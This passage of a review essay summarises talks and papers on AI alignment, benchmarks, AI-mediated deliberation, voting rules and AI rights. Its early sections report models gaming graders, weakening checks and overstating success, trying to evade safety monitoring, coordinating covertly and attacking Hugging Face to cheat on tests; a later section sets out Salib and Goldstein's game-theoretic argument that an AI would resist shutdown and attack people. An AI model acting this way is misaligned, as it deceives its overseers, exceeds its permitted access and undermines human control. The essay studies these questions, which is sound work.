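If one copy used the compact style 70% of the time and the other 20%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both parties would score about zero, and one that sided with the developer would score below zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the model's responses to other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish the task. Whether the late snapshot kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewards honesty or success. Evans's distinction applies here because a model like this could say only true things throughout a test without being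 dependably honest.

These results support Grosse's prediction about consequentialism only in a limited form, because the behaviour Qi and colleagues observed would not be enough for a long-term malign plan. They found no sign that their model tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the current task, and it appeared aligned where there was no clear grader.

A model can still do a lot of damage within a single task. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor for recent incidents of this kind. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause when it assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models.

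Punishment is the least supported of Grosse's three predictions, and none of these studies looked for it. Grosse presumably reasons that an agent that retaliates against people who obstruct it will meet less obstruction later. Punishment would not always be a bad sign, since in Hadfield's simulations the members who punished violations made their group worth belonging to.

### When models deal with one another

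On 18 March 2026 Zhijing Jin, a computer scientist joining the University of Toronto, spoke about how AI models interact with each other, whereas the studies above are all about models working alone or with people. Her team uses simulated societies and games from economics, including the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot.

Suppose four players have 10 points each and can put points into a pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone puts in everything, each player ends up with 20 points. If one player keeps her 10 points while the others put in all of theirs, she finishes with 25 and they finish with 15 each. A player gets back only half of each point she puts in, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If all four are selfish, each ends up with 10 points.

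Models with stronger reasoning were often more prone to this sort of free-riding, according to Jin's abstract for the talk *Emergent AI safety risks in multi-agent LLMs*. This fits the research on cheating, where training for better reasoning also made models more likely to do whatever was rewarded, but it is unexpected if one hopes that more intelligent agents will see the benefits of cooperation. Jin also reports that models' decisions often fall short of the game-theoretic optimum, so some failures may be mistakes rather than selfishness. Jin sees mediation by a neutral agent and binding commitments between agents as promising remedies.

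But more cooperation between AI agents is not always better for people. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for over two months before the attack on Hugging Face, at first to pass messages and coordinate. It would have been better if an agent had refused to join in. Jin's remedies would therefore need a way to identify which agreements between agents harm outsiders.

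### What benchmarks leave out

In a talk on 15 October 2025, David Duvenaud reviewed how models are tested for dangerous capabilities. According to the University of Toronto's *The big picture of LLM dangerous capability evals* (2025), he acknowledged obvious problems with relying on these tests to avoid disasters. Two other speakers have made broader criticisms of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks used to score and compare AI models.

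In February 2025, Catherine Stinson, a philosopher at Queen's University in Ontario, gave a talk titled *Artificial intelligence benchmarks and degenerating research* about "benchmark chasing", the pursuit of high scores for their own sake. In the abstract, Stinson acknowledges that benchmarks were key to the rise of modern AI, but argues that they can entrench a narrow view of what counts as doing a task correctly. Stinson also argues that they distort what researchers choose to work on and favour the wealthy institutions that can afford to train the best models.

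Stinson proposes that AI researchers treat criticism as an essential part of scientific progress and take a wider range of people seriously as experts, but does not offer a better benchmark. Defenders of AI often respond that critics change the standard each time a model passes a test. That complaint is fair against someone who declares in advance that a test would be decisive and then changes her mind, but it is weak when the score has stopped measuring the skill. Rogero reports that Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by a Claude model at a coding benchmark, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successes had come from looking up a known solution. Researchers who chase benchmarks are doing something much like reward hacking.

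Saffron Huang of Anthropic, who spoke on 14 January 2026, argues that most benchmarks are static and often consist of a single question and answer, while people use AI over many exchanges and come to depend on it. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), she gives overreliance as an example of what such tests miss. Overreliance was a major concern in a 2023 survey of 1,000 Americans by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit she co-founded.

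Huang proposes studying AI in use. One of her team's tools, Clio, analyses millions of real conversations while protecting users' privacy, and another uses AI to interview people at scale. The team has catalogued 3,307 values that AI systems express in context. Such studies can also uncover misbehaviour. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions, found that AI agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of cases as severe.

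The best defence of testing is that observing real use comes too late for some dangers, such as a model attacking a hospital's computers. Testers can also deliberately search for rare behaviour, as Anthropic (2026) did in simulations with models from six developers. Controlled tests can identify causes: the comparisons of models before and after training point to one, whereas Transluce's figures cannot show what made the agents overstate their success. Testers can also fix a test that has failed. After the incidents with its own models, Anthropic added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to see whether a model would exceed its limits.

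But Anthropic added that exercise only because its earlier tests had not detected signs of such serious misbehaviour. Models that work out what a grader rewards make this problem worse, since they may do well on any alignment test they recognise. Qi and colleagues trained their model to cheat, yet found it very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything was wrong with it. Monitoring its real use might not have worked much better, because in the simulations it also repeatedly tried to get around the safety monitoring.

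## Talks on who should decide: public deliberation, law and rights for AI

Testing whether an AI system behaves well requires first deciding what good behaviour is, and people other than the user have a stake in that decision. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a table at a popular restaurant. The assistant could book six tables and cancel five at the last minute, which would suit the user but harm others. The developer might prefer it to recommend a restaurant that pays for referrals.

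Iason Gabriel, who works on AI ethics at Google DeepMind, spoke about such assistants in winter 2024. In the abstract for the talk, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel asks what would happen if millions of assistants acted on their users' behalf. Restaurants can tolerate one assistant that makes six bookings, but not a million of them. This raises the question of whose interests an assistant should serve when those of its user, its developer and the rest of society differ. Later speakers proposed ways to settle this question.

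### The Habermas Machine

One approach is to ask people what they want and look for a position they can all accept. In January 2025 the Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield presented an AI mediator that attempts this. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they debated under ideal conditions.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a *Science* paper that Summerfield co-wrote. A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

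1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how she would rank the drafts. The machine combines these predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election, and returns the drafts that do best.
4. The participants rank the returned statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
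5. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements. The participants rank these too, and then choose between the old winner and the new one.

A round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators were trained and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, and people tended to like longer statements, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative,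 but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

Tessler and colleagues also found evidence that people changed their minds. They measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group that split 80% to 20% scored 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average after mediation, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

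The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and its revised statements gave them 36%. Even so, participants moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

The researchers then recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK for an online citizens' assembly, which met for an hour a week for three weeks. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the groups' opinions shifted in the same direction. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, while opinion on Brexit did not change.

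Agreement on a statement does not show that the statement is true. The machine does not check facts, and this assembly did not hear the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally do. Agreement also does not show that people want the same policy, because they may endorse a statement that describes their differences fairly. The answers had no practical consequences, and people may be less accommodating when they have to live with the result.

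Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may undermine the autonomy that makes deliberation worthwhile, and that Habermas never made consensus the aim. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, replying that a statement can record a "settled disagreement" and that several views may persist after deliberation. But the machine favours statements that people will endorse, and more people may endorse a vague statement than an honest account of a dispute. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that simply enlarging the groups could produce short, bland statements.

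They suggest dividing a large group instead. For example, a thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. The experiments tested only groups of up to five, so it is unknown how much of a minority's view would remain after three rounds of compromise.

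Another objection is that people who never meet do not learn to trust each other. The Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post about the experiments, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that their design may lose trust and empathy, and suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts. Such editing would not help with people who refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. The study did not assess any AI output, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, the result will be unrepresentative even if the machine is perfectly fair.

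### How the voting rule changes the result

In February 2026 Kate Larson, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo and Google DeepMind, applied similar ideas to training AI models. Developers typically average people's feedback into a single model. Larson says this approach can silence minorities and cannot handle conflicts between cultures. In her abstract for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, *Who decides what AI values?*, she proposes replacing the average with formal rules for combining preferences.

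The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose five people rate three draft policies for how a chatbot should discuss religion, on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented:

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 32 | 3 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

A utilitarian rule, which adds up the ratings, selects Y. A Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the least satisfied person's rating and selects Z. A ranked vote selects X, because three of the five people prefer it to each of the others. The five people's opinions are the same in all three cases. The example also shows that voting is not always better for minorities than averaging ratings, since X is the worst result for Dee and Eli.

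An earlier version of the Habermas Machine used rules of the first two kinds. The later version uses rankings, partly because nobody knows whether one person's 8 means the same as another's. People can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. If Ann, Ben and Cal dishonestly rated Y at 4, its total would fall to 23 and their favourite, X, would win.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Palomo Hernández objects that every such rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because an explicit rule is easier to inspect and adjust than whatever a model has picked up in training. They are right that it is easier to inspect, but somebody still has to choose it, and a vote on that choice would first need its own rule. Hadfield would add that people's values are products of a normative system, so a table of separate ratings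 leaves out the institutions that shaped them.

### Salib's case for giving AI systems rights

These methods assume that an AI system will do what people decide. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the opposite assumption in his October 2025 talk. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's abstract, *AI rights for human safety*, he argues that AI systems with human-level abilities will by default pursue goals people do not want, and that current law makes a violent conflict more likely.

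In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the fact that the law treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system cannot achieve its own goals once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. Governments would side with the company, which gives the system a reason to disable people in general.

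Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game between two players, with illustrative payoffs. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if both held back.

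Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only under favourable conditions. Suppose humans keep the AI working for them but treat it better than they would like to. The AI will accept this if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans will prefer it to leaving the AI alone if they keep more than 3,000. If there is 5,000 to divide, giving 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to humans satisfies both, but no split works if there is only 3,999. The AI would also know that humans would be tempted to withdraw a right that cost them money.

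Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs such as negligence, which corporations already have. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer drug, and each bargain leaves both sides better off. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because the destroyed side could not sue.

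Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trade adds 500 a year to each side's payoff while both remain peaceful. After five years, each side has gained 3,000 + 5 × 500 = 5,500 from peace, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. A side that expects to be attacked would still do better by attacking (1,000 against 0), so in this simple version trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic, writing that such rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy, the better choice whatever the other side does.

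One objection is that people may soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with the theory of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or inspect ten buildings in an hour, while a person can write one report or inspect one building. The AI gives up ten reports for each building it inspects, and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI pays the person the value of five reports to do an inspection. The example shows that trade can leave both sides better off than not trading, but not that people would earn enough to live on, or that an AI would gain more by trading with them than by seizing the land and energy they use. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and face no threat from them.

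*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the worry that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous one. It concludes that an off-switch governed by due process would be at least as safe and practical as an off-switch in a world where AI systems have no rights. Much would depend on whether the authorities could switch a system off before holding a hearing.

An AI system might also use its earnings to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein answer that wealth gives it something to lose, so fines and other penalties begin to deter it. This is plausible while courts are stronger than the system, but every profitable contract could also improve its chances in a conflict. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that even a superintelligent system would want the law's protection against other AI systems. That would give it a reason to support some legal order, though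 not necessarily one that includes people.

The argument also depends on AI systems having long-term goals. The misbehaving models described earlier mostly sought reward within a single task, and a model like that might have no use for property.

### Leibo's separate bundles

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends only on how AI systems behave, not on whether they are conscious. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, who spoke in March 2026, makes this a general principle. The abstract for his talk, *A pragmatic view of AI personhood* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2026), describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. A society can give different AI systems different parts of the bundle.

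Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone, leaving nobody to sue. Maritime law solved a similar problem long ago. Shipowners were often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allowed people to sue the ship itself, and to have it seized and sold if nobody came to defend it. A court could likewise enforce an agent's duties by seizing its money or ordering a halt to its software, and the agent would not need to be given a vote.

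Other cases call for rights. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognizing it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a community might one day feel similar obligations to an AI that had preserved its language and taught its children for generations.

This flexibility helps with a problem described in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023). If people refuse full rights to AI systems that might be persons, they may end up treating persons as disposable property, but if they grant full rights, even a safety test might violate those rights. Under Leibo's proposal, a society could let an agent own property without giving it a right to refuse tests.

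But the dilemma also points to the most serious objection, which is that if some AI systems can suffer, they can do so whether or not anyone finds it useful to protect them. Leibo and colleagues reply that personhood is always a collective decision and that no hidden fact about an AI's nature will settle what to do. Although this is a reasonable way to decide who can be sued, it is a poor way to decide who can be hurt, because a community could find it convenient to ignore an AI's suffering, as communities have often ignored that of people and animals.

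The comparison with ships also has a practical weakness. Suing a ship works partly because the ship is valuable and hard to hide, so its owner has a reason to come to court. But a developer could release an agent that holds hardly any money and leave the liability with it. Compulsory insurance would help, as would a register of agents, which Leibo and colleagues mention as one way to make them identifiable.

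### Suchman and Ahmed on who is left out

All of these proposals require someone to list the parties whose interests count. In November 2025, Lucy Suchman lectured on people who are affected by an AI system but never consulted. She took the term "closed world" from the historian Paul Edwards, who used it for the vision of dominance and containment behind the Cold War arms race. In her abstract, Suchman finds the same vision in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an American project to connect military sensors and forces in a single network.

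Such a system needs a clear line between friend and enemy. Suchman argues that real relationships are too tangled for this, and that much of what matters about them never becomes data. A man who appears in the records as a fighter's frequent contact might be his brother, his creditor or his doctor. More data may reduce mistakes about where someone is or whom he telephoned, but it does not settle what makes someone an enemy. Suchman wants to raise the question of demilitarisation, which a debate about accuracy tends to exclude.

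Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asks whose intelligence and whose ethics people have in mind when they talk about ethical AI. *Hope, faith, and stories*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's recap of his seminar, describes three studies in rural Bangladesh. Villagers who bet on cricket at the tea stall rely on faith, luck and national loyalty more than on probabilities. Someone with a broken hand may see a doctor for the bone and a witch for the underlying cause, which can lead to a conversation about family tensions or money. Women make quilts that record the year's events in concrete symbols, where a Western researcher might draw a bar chart.

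Ahmed concludes that the dominant model of AI ethics, which draws on Western traditions, does too little to strengthen these communities' voices. A health assistant built on that model might treat the visit to the witch as misinformation to correct, and miss what the patient gets from it. The Habermas Machine would have a related difficulty with a quilt, because it works on short written opinions with reasons. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or in other languages.

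Unjust norms are as much of a problem here as they are for Hadfield. In one of Ahmed's own examples, caste determines who may train to make Hindu idols, so only members of certain families can enter the profession. A developer who deferred to "the community" would have to decide whether to listen to those families or to the people they exclude. Ahmed's advice to an audience member suggests a partial reply. When she asked whether his findings applied to Indigenous peoples in North America, he said that scholars should not assume so and should find out where the similarities and differences lie. The same care would reveal disagreements within a village, but not how to resolve them.

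### Bakiner on safeguards, self-regulation and law

On 7 October 2026, Onur Bakiner of Seattle University compared technical safeguards, self-regulation by companies, and law as ways of governing AI. In the abstract of an earlier talk on the same subject, *Governing AI* (University of Minnesota, 2025), Bakiner says that all three have weaknesses, some more than others, and that good governance cannot be separated from struggles for justice and equality.

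The other talks illustrate these weaknesses. A technical safeguard such as the Habermas Machine's model of voters can be less accurate for some people than for others. Self-regulation leaves the final decision with the company. Google DeepMind, which employs Gabriel, Larson and Leibo and developed the Habermas Machine, has clearly thought about public participation, but these proposals would not oblige it to act on what the public said. Law can oblige a company to act, but legislatures are slow, and if Salib is right, existing property law makes matters worse.

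Bakiner's talk also covered public participation, which can improve all three but takes time. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed the formula for allocating donated kidneys after patients, doctors and others objected that the old one was unfair. The process took 20 years and several rounds of public consultation, and it produced a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised.
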